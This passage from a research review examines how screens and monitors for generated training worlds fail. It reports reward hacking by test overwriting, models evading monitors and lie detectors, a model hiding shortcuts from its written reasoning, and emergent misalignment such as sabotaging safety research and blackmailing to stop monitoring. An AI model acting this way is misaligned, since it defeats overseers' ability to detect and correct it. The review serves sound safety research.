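Two studies described earlier come close to covering the whole chain. *EVO-WAM* retrained a robot model on its own screened output, and Xing and colleagues tuned a simulator on classifier scores and then trained a robot controller in it. The robots performed better in both studies. But the screens checked only whether tasks were complete and the output was consistent, and neither study tracked the share of accepted worlds that were defective as tuning went on. No study seems to have selected a generator using a content or safety screen and then trained an agent on the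 worlds that passed.

The closest research on safety screens goes no further than training the generator. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) tuned a text generator for the safety classifier that would later screen its output. The reward favoured answers that scored far from the classifier's cutoff, because the classifier is least reliable near it, and the generator and classifier worked better together than before tuning. But a blind spot can also be far from the cutoff, and this reward would do nothing to discourage a defective world that the classifier confidently passes.

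Even perfect screening might not stop a generator from producing unwanted content. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained image generators only on pictures that had passed a safety filter, and every generator still produced some unsafe images. The result held with different filters. The researchers attribute it to the generators combining elements of individually safe pictures, rather than to unsafe pictures that the filter missed. A world generator retrained on its own screened worlds could produce unwanted content in the same way, even if no world with such content had ever passed the screen.

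Other studies cover the second half of the chain, where an agent trains on screened worlds but the screen hasn't influenced the generator. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* compared several ways of checking and repairing 500 generated websites before training web agents on them. Simple rules for broken links and mismatched data reduced the average number of defects per site from 12.4 to 9.8, but people completed only 27.2% of the tasks, compared with 36.9% on the unchecked sites. With the full system, they completed 91.4%. Removing that system's check that tasks could be completed lowered the trained agents' success rate on new generated sites from 58.7% to 38.5%, so a gap in a screen can measurably harm an agent. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) found that agents trained on unfiltered terminal tasks did worse and learned shortcuts from faulty scoring rules.

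In robotics, *GE-Sim 2.0* (2026) ran a robot controller inside a video simulator, had a judge score the simulated attempts, and retrained the controller on the best ones together with its original data. The retrained controller did better on real robots. *VLAW* (2026) also used a learned judge to select successful simulated attempts, and its controller improved over two rounds. Removing the real successes from the training data made the results worse.

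Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, compared videos generated from robot commands with what the same commands did in a physics-based simulator. They found that video models trained on expert demonstrations became less accurate when the commands departed from what an expert would do. Some of the videos looked plausible but showed the wrong movement.

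A screen for visual quality would miss those videos. Chen and colleagues screened every clip for sharpness, smoothness and whether the robot's arm stayed intact. One expert-trained model, LingBotVA, passed 95.6% of the time, and another, Cosmos-Predict2.5, passed 87.1%. But LingBotVA's robot arms strayed from the correct path by about 4.7 centimetres on a combined measure of position and rotation, compared with 1.9 for Cosmos-Predict2.5. A developer who chose between them by pass rate would have picked the model that followed commands less accurately.

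## Does it matter whether rejected outputs are discarded or penalised?

The closest controlled comparisons use language models that write code or answer questions, not generators of training worlds. An automatic monitor judges the model's answers during reinforcement learning, much as a classifier screens worlds, and the researchers know which answers are actually bad.

When the monitor rejects an answer, the training program can discard it by leaving it out of the update, so the model learns neither to repeat it nor to avoid it. The program can instead keep the answer and subtract a penalty from its reward, which makes similar answers less likely. Penalising discourages the bad behaviour more strongly, but it also gives the model more information about the monitor. The update now contains both bad answers that the monitor caught and bad answers that it missed, and the difference in their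 rewards comes entirely from the monitor.

### A coding task with a way to cheat

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on programming problems. A flaw in the environment let the model overwrite the tests that graded its work. A program that passed the tests earned 3.5 points, whether it was correct or had cheated, and a wrong program that compiled earned 0.5. The standard penalty for a detected cheat was 3 points, so it earned the same 0.5 as an honest failure that compiled.

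The team published a first round of results in December 2025, with 200 training steps and three runs per setting. A larger study followed in November 2026, with 400 steps and ten runs. Runs of the same setting differed only in the random seed, which mainly changes the order of the problems. In the first round, the model without a monitor went from almost never cheating to cheating on about 79% of test problems.

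That round tried five monitors. The first was perfect, because the researchers could check every answer against the real tests. The second and third were this monitor with some verdicts flipped at random, so that one was right 90% of the time and the other 70%. The fourth was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and the fifth was a language model acting as judge.

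With the perfect monitor, penalising kept cheating at about 0%, while discarding left it at 0.9%, even though no cheat ever contributed to an update. The researchers attribute this to some answers that tampered with the tests without gaining from it, which the monitor did not count as cheating. Discarding the successful cheats did not discourage this tampering, which grew during training and brought some real cheating with it.

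Across all five monitors, cheating rose above 20% in four of the 15 runs that discarded answers and one of the 15 that penalised them, a gap that could easily be chance. The one failure under penalties came with the 90% monitor rather than the 70% one, which shows how much luck affects results with three runs per setting. Discarding did less damage to the model's programming ability, with models solving about 2.3 percentage points more problems than under penalties at the same monitor accuracy (p = 0.03). Penalising a good answer by mistake teaches the model to avoid it, while discarding it only wastes the answer.

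### Why heavy discarding can backfire

Suppose the model writes 16 answers to one problem. Two are right, six fail without cheating, and eight cheat, and the monitor catches seven of those eight. The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), reinforces answers that score above their group's average and discourages those below it.

| Kind of answer | Number | Reward if the caught cheats are discarded | Reward if they are penalised |
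| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Honest failure | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cheat, caught | 7 | left out | 0.5 |
| Cheat, missed | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Average of the answers that count | | 1.5 | 1.06 |

If the program discards the caught cheats, the only cheat left in the group is 2 points above average, so the net push is towards cheating. If it penalises them, each of the seven is 0.56 points below average, and together they outweigh the missed cheat, which is 2.44 points above. The net push is then against cheating. But the push towards the missed cheat is stronger than it was under discarding, so if that cheat is recognisably different from the others, training favours its kind more strongly.

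Discarding also shrinks the batch of 256 answers used at each step, so each remaining answer counts for more. Right answers were rare on these problems, so a missed cheat was often one of the few answers with a high reward. In one run with the probe, the share of discarded answers passed 50%, and cheats came to dominate what remained. The researchers note that cheating can increase sharply like this within a few steps, even when the monitor stays accurate.

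The judge in the first round was right about 67% of the time on held-out answers, but only about 50% of the time on the answers the model produced in training. Penalising the answers it rejected still protected against cheating, probably because the judge caught about 85% to 95% of the cheats and made most of its errors on honest answers. When the program discarded the rejected answers instead, two of the three runs ended in cheating.

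### Random errors and errors with a pattern

In the larger study, Wong and colleagues used monitors that had less information about the particular cheat. They trained a probe on examples of deception from other datasets, and gave a judge, Qwen3 235B, a general description of cheating that did not mention the flaw. On held-out answers, the judge was 86% accurate, caught 67% of cheats and wrongly rejected 3.5% of other answers. The probe was 76% accurate and caught 51% of cheats. When either monitor supplied the penalties, most runs still ended with more cheats than correct answers, which the researchers counted as cheating, or with correctness below half its starting rate.

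Monitors with random errors did better than these figures would suggest. Those with 90% and 70% accuracy matched or beat the realistic monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both in suppressing cheating and in how well the model could program afterwards. The 70% monitor caught about the same share of cheats as the judge but wrongly rejected 30% of honest answers, compared with the judge's 3.5%. Its advantage was that its errors had no pattern for the model to learn, so no kind of cheat was safer than any other.

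When a monitor's errors are random, the model can't predict which cheats will get through. If the monitor is right 90% of the time, a cheat earns 3.5 points one time in ten and 0.5 otherwise, or 0.8 on average. When cheating usually took off in training, the model was solving about 35% of problems honestly, and an honest attempt earned about 1.25 on average, even after some undeserved penalties. Honest attempts therefore earned more than cheating would have. But if the monitor has a blind spot, a cheat that falls in it earns the full 3.5 nearly every time. The reweighting equation for retraining implies that random errors don't give defective worlds an advantage either, because no kind of defective world passes at a higher rate than sound worlds.

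Accuracy before training poorly predicted which judge would stay reliable during training. GLM 5.1, a stronger model than Qwen3 235B, scored slightly lower on the held-out answers (85.2% against 85.7%), but the model trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for the one trained with Qwen3 235B. More capable judges tended to lose less accuracy during training, though the researchers say they would need to test more judges to be sure.

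Adding a second judge may not help much either. In three runs against the Qwen3 judge, that judge's accuracy on the model's answers fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. Either the judges already shared weaknesses, or what the model learned from the Qwen3 judge also worked on the others.

### How strongly the verdict should count

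Wong and colleagues also varied how much the monitor contributed to the reward. In the strongest version, the penalty was proportional to the monitor's score, so the model could gain from any small change that lowered the score. A fixed penalty above a threshold gave the model less information, and discarding flagged outputs gave it the least. They varied the penalty from half to twice the reward for a correct program, and moved the threshold so that the monitor flagged outputs more or less often.

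The model cheated less when the monitor's signal had more weight (a correlation of −0.65). Small or infrequent penalties had no effect, because cheating was still rewarded overall. But with probes, a stronger signal also correlated with more evasion, though more weakly (about 0.24 in magnitude). At the most extreme setting, a proportional penalty at double weight, 40% of runs degenerated until the model produced only wrong answers.

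When the monitor was a probe, it gradually lost its ability to recognise cheats that it would have caught at the start if rejected outputs were penalised. Discarding the outputs instead preserved that ability, but some runs still ended in cheating because the model moved towards cheats that the probe had always missed. With judges, discarding had no benefit. The researchers therefore recommend discarding only for probes, and setting monitors to catch as much as possible even if this causes more false rejections.

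This seems to conflict with the first round, in which penalties worked better than discarding even with a probe. The results probably differ because the probes did. The first was trained on examples of this specific cheat, so a penalty based on it left the model few of the probe's mistakes to exploit. The later one was trained on deception in general and missed about half of the cheats.

Two other tasks gave mixed support. In one, the model could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, and in the other by padding a biography with invented facts. On the diagnosis task, combining the recommendations reduced cheating to the level of a model trained without the flaw, with both probes and judges. On the biography task, the improved judge eliminated cheating, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9 percentage points, and discarding did slightly worse there than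 penalising.

Easier problems reduced cheating in the coding task whatever the monitor did. Without any monitor, every run on the standard problems ended in cheating, but only 60% of runs on an easier set did, and in those the cheating started about 70 steps later. If the model can earn the reward honestly, it has less to gain from cheating. The physics-animation models described earlier may also have had less to gain, because they could earn reward by repairing broken programs.

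### When does training with a lie detector produce honesty?

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested a less direct use of a monitor. The study used a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. An answer counted as deceptive if it contradicted information in the prompt. A lie detector trained on 5% of the data then influenced the preference labels on the rest. The simulated labeller gave 2 points to a lie that the detector missed, 1 to a truthful answer, and −1 to a lie that the detector caught. The detector affected the language model's training only through these labels and never penalised the model directly.

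They trained models on these labels in two ways. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the fixed pairs of answers. For GRPO, they first trained a reward model on the pairs, and the language model then wrote new answers and learned from their scores. The results differed sharply:

- With DPO, fewer than 25% of the answers were lies at realistic catch rates, and the share rose gradually as the detector got worse.
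- With GRPO, the model was mostly honest when the detector caught nearly all lies, but once the catch rate fell below about 0.7 to 0.75, more than 85% of its answers were lies.

The GRPO threshold is much higher than it would be if the detector missed lies at random. If the detector caught a random share *c* of lies, a lie would earn 2 − 3*c* points on average, which is less than a true answer earns whenever *c* is above a third. Yet a GRPO model trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies lied in 93% of its answers, and almost all of those lies scored below the detector's cutoff. The model had evidently found the kinds of lie that the detector missed. Wong and colleagues measured the same difference between random and patterned errors, and here it roughly doubles the catch rate that training needs.

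Cundy and Gleave attribute the gap between GRPO and DPO to exploration. A GRPO model writes several answers to each question and gets immediate feedback on which ones score well, whereas a DPO model sees only one pair per question and can't try anything new. Giving the reward model more exact information about the labeller's scores also generally led to more lying at a given catch rate, which likewise suggests that more information about the detector makes evasion easier.

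The strength of a penalty on KL divergence from an honest starting model also affected how often models lied. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, strengthening the penalty brought the lying rate down towards zero, and weakening it enough brought undetected lies up to about 90%. At a catch rate near 90%, it made much less difference. However, penalising departures from normal output may hide a fault without removing it. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared two reinforcement learning runs in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks. The model trained without a KL penalty reasoned openly about cheating, while the model trained with one cheated but gave a different picture in its written reasoning. The comparison fits this idea, but it included only one run of each kind.

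### Google's accidental experiment

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a related effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage containing these figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

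Google did not compare penalising with discarding, so the incident can't show which is safer. It does show that a monitor's own count can mislead, since anyone who tracked only the mentions would have seen a large improvement while the problem got worse.

### What should carry over to world generators

The coding experiments had two sources of reward, the tests and the monitor, but a generator rewarded only for passing its screen has one. If the training program discarded every rejected world, the remaining worlds would all have the same reward, and a method like GRPO would have no differences in reward to learn from. For this generator, discarding rejected worlds therefore means fine-tuning on the ones that pass, while penalising them means using the verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning.

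With exact optimization, a penalty would then only make the selection stronger. If a pass earns 1 point and a failure loses *k* points, a world that passes with probability *s* earns (1 + *k*)*s* − *k* on average, so setting *k* to 1 has the same effect as doubling the reward for a pass. In the running example, a setting that brings edge levels to 39% of the output without a penalty would bring them to about 97% with one. A developer who adds a penalty should therefore expect the same drift, but sooner, unless they tighten the limit on KL divergence to match.

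The pressure towards defective worlds should often be weaker than the pressure to cheat in these experiments, where a successful cheat earned seven times as much as an honest failure and honest success was rare. A generator that can easily make sound worlds gains much less by switching to edge levels, which pass 98% of the time, compared with 80% for sound worlds. When it can hardly ever fulfil a request properly, the pressure is closer to what the coding model faced.

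The advantage of discarding with probes probably does not transfer to screening worlds. It depended on a monitor that read the model's own internal activity. Screens for worlds examine the finished world, just as the judges examined finished answers, and discarding made no difference with judges. The shrinking batch does not have to be a problem, because a developer can generate more worlds until the training set is full, although that does not improve the mix.

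Developers should not use the catch-rate threshold of 0.7 as a target for screens. It depends on the points that Cundy and Gleave assigned to lies and truths, on a starting model that already tended to be honest, and on a single dataset. They expect the exact threshold to change with the data. The finding about random errors is better supported, because it follows from the reweighting equation as well as from Wong and colleagues' runs. If two screens have similar catch rates, a developer should prefer the one whose false passes are scattered across many kinds of defect, even if it rejects more sound worlds.

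## What do the defective worlds that get through do to an agent?

Training reinforces whatever earns reward, so a flaw that yields high reward can shape an agent's behaviour far out of proportion to the share of worlds that contain it.

### How a flaw in 2% of worlds can supply 17% of the reward

Suppose 2% of the generated worlds contain an exploit, a trick that earns the full reward without doing the task. In the other worlds, the agent succeeds on 10% of its attempts. If it attempts 1,000 worlds once each and uses every exploit, it earns 20 rewards from exploits and 98 from doing the task, so exploits supply 17% of its rewards.

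The share is tiny at first because the agent rarely finds the exploit by chance. The table uses an assumed 10% success rate for attempts that don't use the exploit.

| How often the agent uses the exploit where it exists | Rewards from the exploit, per 1,000 attempts | Share of all reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 2 | 2.0% |
| 50% | 10 | 9.2% |
| 100% | 20 | 16.9% |

The exploit accounts for a larger share of reward when worlds are harder. Once fully learned, it supplies just over half of all reward if the honest success rate is 2%, but only 4% if that rate is 50%. The exploit consists of the same few moves each time, while honest successes draw on many different skills, so training probably reinforces the exploit more consistently than any one of those skills.

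The agent won't necessarily cheat everywhere. If it only tried the trick in every world, it would earn a reward on 2% of its attempts, compared with 10% if it only did the task. It does better by learning to recognise the exploitable worlds, or by trying the trick first wherever that has no downside. An agent that recognises exploitable worlds would behave normally in every sound world, so testing it only in sound worlds would miss the problem.

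### Worlds that waste training

Some defective worlds contain impossible tasks. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, fewer than half of the tasks on the raw generated websites were feasible. Checking and repairing the sites raised that share to 94.8%. The researchers then trained the same small agent on either raw or repaired sites and tested it on three existing web benchmarks it had not trained on.

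| Training sites | WebArena (subset) | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired, reward only for finishing | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| Repaired, with extra reward for verified progress | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

If the agent on the raw sites was also rewarded only for finishing, repair alone accounts for slightly more than half of the gain on WebShop and MiniWoB++. On WebArena, the difference between the first two rows is within the margin of error.

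The researchers also put defects back into repaired sites, one kind at a time, and retrained the agent. The most common defects, such as placeholder text and malformed dates, often did little harm. Rarer ones that made a task impossible, such as a missing submit button, lowered success the most. The number of defects that a screen misses is therefore a poor measure of how much they harm the agent.

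### Worlds that teach false dynamics

In other worlds the agent can finish the task, but the world responds incorrectly to its actions. One component of the website system checks every change to a site's stored data, such as a submitted order. Without that check, 93.9% of tasks were still feasible, but the share of updates that broke the site's own rules rose from 2.8% to 14.3%. The trained agent's success rate on new generated sites fell from 58.7% to 48.1%.

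Learned simulators, such as the robot video models described earlier, are especially prone to this. In an early example, *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned copy of a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, but the trick did not work in the real game.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines this problem, called model exploitation. A learned world is exploitable if it ranks some pair of strategies in the opposite order from reality. The paper proves that, apart from trivial cases, such a pair always exists when the agent can choose from a large enough range of strategies. Limiting the agent to a fixed list of strategies doesn't guarantee safety either. But the proof shows only that a reversed pair exists, so training may never find it, and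 the loss may be small. The paper also derives a limit on how far ahead the agent can plan before serious reversals become possible.

In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues trained a humanoid robot's controller to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. The training took place entirely inside a video model, which had learned from 16.5 hours of recordings of the real robot, and the controller found errors in that model. In one generated sequence, the controller moved the hand into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed away from the box and pulled it closer with what the researchers call an "invisible force".

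The researchers ran the exploiting controller on the real robot and retrained the video model on recordings of the results. After seven rounds, which added 4.4 hours of data, neither trick worked in the model. A controller trained in the final model lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts. Another, trained in the same model with a more standard reinforcement learning method, succeeded once, though it had also learned less well inside the model. The published comparisons don't include a controller trained in the unrepaired model, so we can't tell from them how much the repairs contributed to the success.

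Amigo and colleagues also showed that a worse simulator can produce worse controllers. They trained some controllers inside a smaller, less accurate model, which sometimes made a cube appear from nowhere. These controllers failed in all ten attempts on each of three real robots.

A screen can encourage such errors if it tests for the wrong thing. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a simulated maze where one route reaches the goal in three steps by passing through a wall, while a legitimate route takes seven. A person may choose the three-step route when asked which is better at the task, but the seven-step route when asked which is more realistic. Several of the video judges described earlier mainly check whether the task was completed.

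False dynamics also make tests unreliable. The robot study *WoVR* (2026) illustrates a simulated grasp that succeeds while the same movements fail on the real robot. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that seven video models poorly reproduced how and when robot controllers fail, so a controller could look ready for use when it isn't. A developer who trains and tests an agent in the same simulator may not notice that the agent depends on the simulator's errors.

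### Worlds that reward unwanted conduct

A world can also respond correctly but reward the wrong behaviour. In another of Amigo and colleagues' tasks, a four-legged robot had to push a cube into a goal. With short episodes, the standard method learned to approach the cube and back away repeatedly, collecting a small reward each time. Doubling the episode length solved this problem.

Agents sometimes learn to exploit the flaws in defective worlds. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that models consistently learned to exploit the flaws in four training environments without being told to. But in EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to cheat on coding tasks very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

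In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that a few examples of cheating in the training data can lead a model to learn to cheat. Their task was to combine given numbers to reach a target, and a model could cheat by editing the file that tested its answer. When they trained eight models directly by reinforcement learning, six did not learn to cheat. They then collected solutions from a stronger model and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these used the cheat, which the test could not detect. After fine-tuning on this set, two of those six models learned during reinforcement learning to cheat on more than 96% of problems. Another model of similar size, Llama 3.1 8B, still did not learn to cheat.

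When the researchers removed these false passes before fine-tuning one of the two affected models, that model barely cheated during reinforcement learning and solved more problems honestly than with any other remedy they tried.

However, every problem in this experiment could be cheated on, whereas the calculation above assumed that only 2% could. The experiment shows that a small share of bad examples can start the cheating, but not how much the agent would cheat if few problems allowed it.

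### Does learned cheating spread?

There is fairly good evidence that cheating carries over to similar tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on ordinary programming problems that were not part of the training. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38% for one model and from 4% to 41% for another. The models mostly copied the expected answers into their programs instead of editing the test file, so they had apparently learned to look for shortcuts in general rather than a single trick.

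It is less clear whether cheating leads to unrelated misconduct. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude models that learned to cheat on coding tasks later sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar effect when they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. Runs that learned to cheat scored higher on a combined measure of misconduct, which included blackmailing people to stop a monitoring system and framing a colleague. Scores did not rise in runs that never learned to cheat.

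Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the Anthropic experiment with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). Cheating was common, but broader misconduct varied greatly between runs. One model framed a colleague in 65% of trials, while others barely changed. An earlier OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), found no misconduct on its main test in models that had learned to cheat, but one of them became more deceptive about its use of tools as it learned to cheat.

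These differences may depend on the model, the training method or what the model already associates with cheating. All of these experiments used language models on coding tasks, so they provide little evidence about other cases, such as a robot that learned to exploit a flawed simulator.

A narrower kind of spread may matter more for generated worlds. OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it works out what its grader will reward and acts on that, and reports that several leading models reason this way during training without being prompted. An agent with this habit could look for scoring flaws in worlds it has never seen.

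### Can a prompt limit the spread?

In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable in this setting. They hope the model will then treat cheating as following instructions, not as evidence that it is dishonest in general. They remove the prompt after training.

Inoculation worked well in Jose and Stastny's experiment. The inoculated models still cheated on the training problems, but their misconduct scores were about the same as those of models that never learned to cheat. Training the model beforehand on about 56,000 invented documents that approved of cheating did not work. The model spoke more favourably of cheating, but after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were higher, at 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

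Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit from inoculation prompts. On two of their tests, the run with the most misconduct used an inoculation prompt, but they did only one run per prompt.

Even when inoculation works, the behaviour can return. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), inoculation cut misaligned answers from 11% to 6%, but some harmless-looking instructions raised the rate again. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a related method that marks unsafe training material with an invented word. The model's misconduct score was 0.21 under an ordinary prompt and 0.51 under one that mentioned quarantine. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) helps to explain this, as it found that the behaviour came back most strongly under prompts that put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training.

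This is a particular weakness for agents trained in generated worlds, because developers build those worlds to resemble the websites, offices and kitchens where the agent will work. If the agent mistakes ordinary use for training, it may act as though it still has permission to cheat.

Developers also have to know what to inoculate against. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) lists this as a limitation and adds that the effect may weaken with longer training. Nobody knows in advance which exploits a screen will miss. A general permission to cheat may cover many of these exploits, but it would not help with false physics, which the agent has no reason to regard as cheating.

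### Could imperfect worlds add useful variety?

Some imperfect worlds may be worth letting through. Robotics researchers often randomly vary a simulator's friction, lighting and textures, including values that are rare in the real world, so that the robot doesn't depend on one exact setting. When Ha and Schmidhuber made their learned game more random, the agent found it harder to exploit and did better in the real game. Strict screening can also reject unusual but sound worlds.

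The web study only partly supports this. Since cosmetic defects did little harm, a screen that rejected every site with placeholder text would probably lose more in variety than it gained. But the study didn't find that such defects helped, and agents trained on the repaired sites did better on all three outside benchmarks. The wrong programs in Zhou and colleagues' retraining experiment also added roughly nothing. In both cases, though, the defective examples replaced sound ones, so these studies didn't test whether adding imperfect worlds to a full set of sound ones would help.

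The robotics examples also involve a different kind of error. When friction changes at random, the agent has no consistent mistake to rely on, but a blind spot leaves the same mistake in many worlds.

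## How can designers tell that the pass rate no longer means what it did?

Developers usually test a screen before they rely on it, but repeating the test on the same saved levels can't show that the generator has drifted. In the running example, they could save the 1,000 defective levels from the first batch and count how many the screen rejects. It rejects 857, a catch rate of 85.7%. If they repeat this test after each round of retraining the generator, the result stays at about 85.7%, because neither the screen nor the saved levels have changed. But the generator no longer makes the same mix of defects. The catch rate on its new defective levels is about 31% after one round of retraining, 4% after two, and 2% after ten.

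Old error rates cause trouble in another way. Developers can label a small set of worlds, work out the screen's pass rates for sound worlds (*p*) and defective ones (*f*), and use these to convert later pass rates into estimates of quality:

sound share = (pass rate − *f*) ÷ (*p* − *f*)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) examines corrections of this type, which rely on the judge's error rates staying fixed. In the first batch, *p* is 80% and *f* is 14.3%. After ten rounds of retraining, the formula gives a sound share of 102%, when the true share is 92%. After 20 rounds it gives 111%, when the true share is 61%. The correction fails because *f* has risen to 98%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found a similar problem when a judge's error rates were measured on one model and reused for another, which is in effect what happens when a generator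 is retrained. Even moderate differences between the models distorted the estimates, especially comparisons between models.

A more varied test set may help a little. *RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested image reward models of several sizes on comparisons held out from their own training data and on comparisons from public benchmarks. The 4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 2-billion-parameter one on the familiar comparisons (65.4% against 69.4%) but better on the unfamiliar ones (71.9% against 69.6%). One image generator tuned on the larger reward model also did better with human evaluators (79.5 out of 100 against 75.3). With another generator, the two reward models gave almost equal results, so the evidence is weak.

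### Labelling survivors in every round

The most direct check is to draw survivors at random in every round and have people inspect them fully. In a sample of 300, the developers should expect about 6 defective levels from the first batch, 23 from the tenth and 117 from the twentieth. If they find none, the true rate is probably below about 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce at least one defect in 95% of such samples.

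The number of defects alone reveals the trend slowly, since by the fifth batch the expected count has risen only from 6 to 9, which could easily be chance. The kinds of defect are more informative. About four of the first six would be edge levels, so inspectors who sort defects by kind could notice the blind spot before any retraining. Rarer flaws are much harder to find this way. If edge levels started at one in 10,000, they would take about 22 rounds to reach 1% of survivors, and only 23 more to reach half. Labeling also takes time. At ten minutes per level, 300 levels take 50 hours in every round.

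*CasualSynth* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of this kind for a system that writes synthetic records such as clinical notes. A language model turns a list of facts into text, and a verifier checks that the text agrees with the facts. If it doesn't, the model gets a correction and tries again, up to ten times. The "hallucination reinforcement rate" is the share of accepted texts in which a person found a factual error that the verifier had missed. It was 8.2% at the loosest of five verifier settings, 1.8% at the default and 0.8% at the strictest. The strictest setting also rejected about 22% of valid texts, and the accuracy of the accepted data fell from 99.1% to 94.3%, which the researchers attribute to needless rewriting.

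Nobody retrained a generator on the accepted texts, so each figure is a one-time measurement. A developer who retrains would have to measure the error rate again in every round. Detecting small differences in that rate also takes many labels. In a sample of 500 texts, rates of 1.8% and 0.8% would mean nine errors and four, which are too close to distinguish reliably.

Human inspectors make mistakes too. If they wrongly reject 2% of sound levels, they will report about 12 defects in the first 300 survivors, twice the true number. In *RoboProbe* (Yang, Ni and colleagues, 2026), two people independently labeled 761 generated robot videos for five kinds of physical fault, such as an object passing through a table. They agreed on 85.7% to 94.6% of the videos, depending on the fault. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.67 to 0.86.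 The annotators then settled their disagreements by discussion, and an audit looking for a 2% defect rate would need to do the same.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for known human error rates. The correction assumes that, among worlds of the same true quality, people's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. Inspectors who never walk to the edge of the map violate that assumption. They would find about two defective levels in the first 300 survivors and none in the tenth batch, so their audit would show an improvement.

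### Choosing which worlds to label

Developers can find more defects with the same number of labels by choosing worlds that are more likely to be defective, such as those that took many attempts to pass. In the earlier example of 2,000 requests with unlimited retries, 75% of the 770 accepted worlds that took five or more attempts are defective, compared with 15% of the other 1,230. This method mostly finds worlds that passed by luck. It would rarely find edge levels, which nearly always pass on the first attempt.

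To find a blind spot, developers can look at the worlds that the screen accepts most consistently. If the screen is a language model whose verdicts vary between readings, they can run it 20 times on the first batch and keep only the levels that pass every time. If the readings are independent, about 171 of the 10,000 levels remain, and 67 of those, or 39%, are edge levels. Edge levels reach the same share after 20 rounds of retraining, because both procedures multiply each level's weight by its pass rate 20 times. Developers can therefore preview the drift before retraining. This takes only about 47,000 readings, because most levels drop out early, and a person can then inspect the remaining 171.

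The preview is useless for a screening program that always gives the same verdict on the same level. If it gives graded scores, developers can reasonably check the highest-scoring levels instead. A sample chosen in any of these ways overstates the overall defect rate, so developers also need the random sample.

Designers should also label some of the rejected worlds. Most of the levels rejected from the first batch are sound, and rejecting them speeds up the drift. Cheng and colleagues log every set of facts that the language model can't turn into an accepted text within ten attempts. With a 70-billion-parameter model, 82% of typical cases and 18% of unusual ones passed on the first attempt. After ten attempts, 99% and 88% had passed. A log like this shows developers which kinds of world are disappearing from the training set.

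### Adding a screen that never selects anything

Designers can run a held-out screen, which judges the generator's output but never influences what it trains on. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a language model on one judge's scores and, every 20 steps, graded its answers with both that judge and a stronger one from a different model family. It tracked the gap between the two scores and the "overclaim fraction", the share of criteria that the training judge marked as met but the stronger judge did not. The warning sign is a gap that widens during training. The paper ignored the gap's size because a judge that is always a little harsh shifts its scores by a constant amount.

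*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three leading models from different companies as the reference. It counts a criterion as met only when all three agree that it is.

Suppose the running example has two held-out screens. The first accepts 75% of sound levels, 5% of plainly defective ones and 30% of edge levels. The second differs only in accepting 98% of edge levels, so it shares the original screen's blind spot. The table shows the pass rate of each new batch.

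| Rounds of retraining | Original screen | Held-out screen that catches most edge levels | Held-out screen with the same blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 79.8% | 74.0% | 74.9% |
| 10 | 81.4% | 71.5% | 76.8% |
| 20 | 87.0% | 57.4% | 84.0% |

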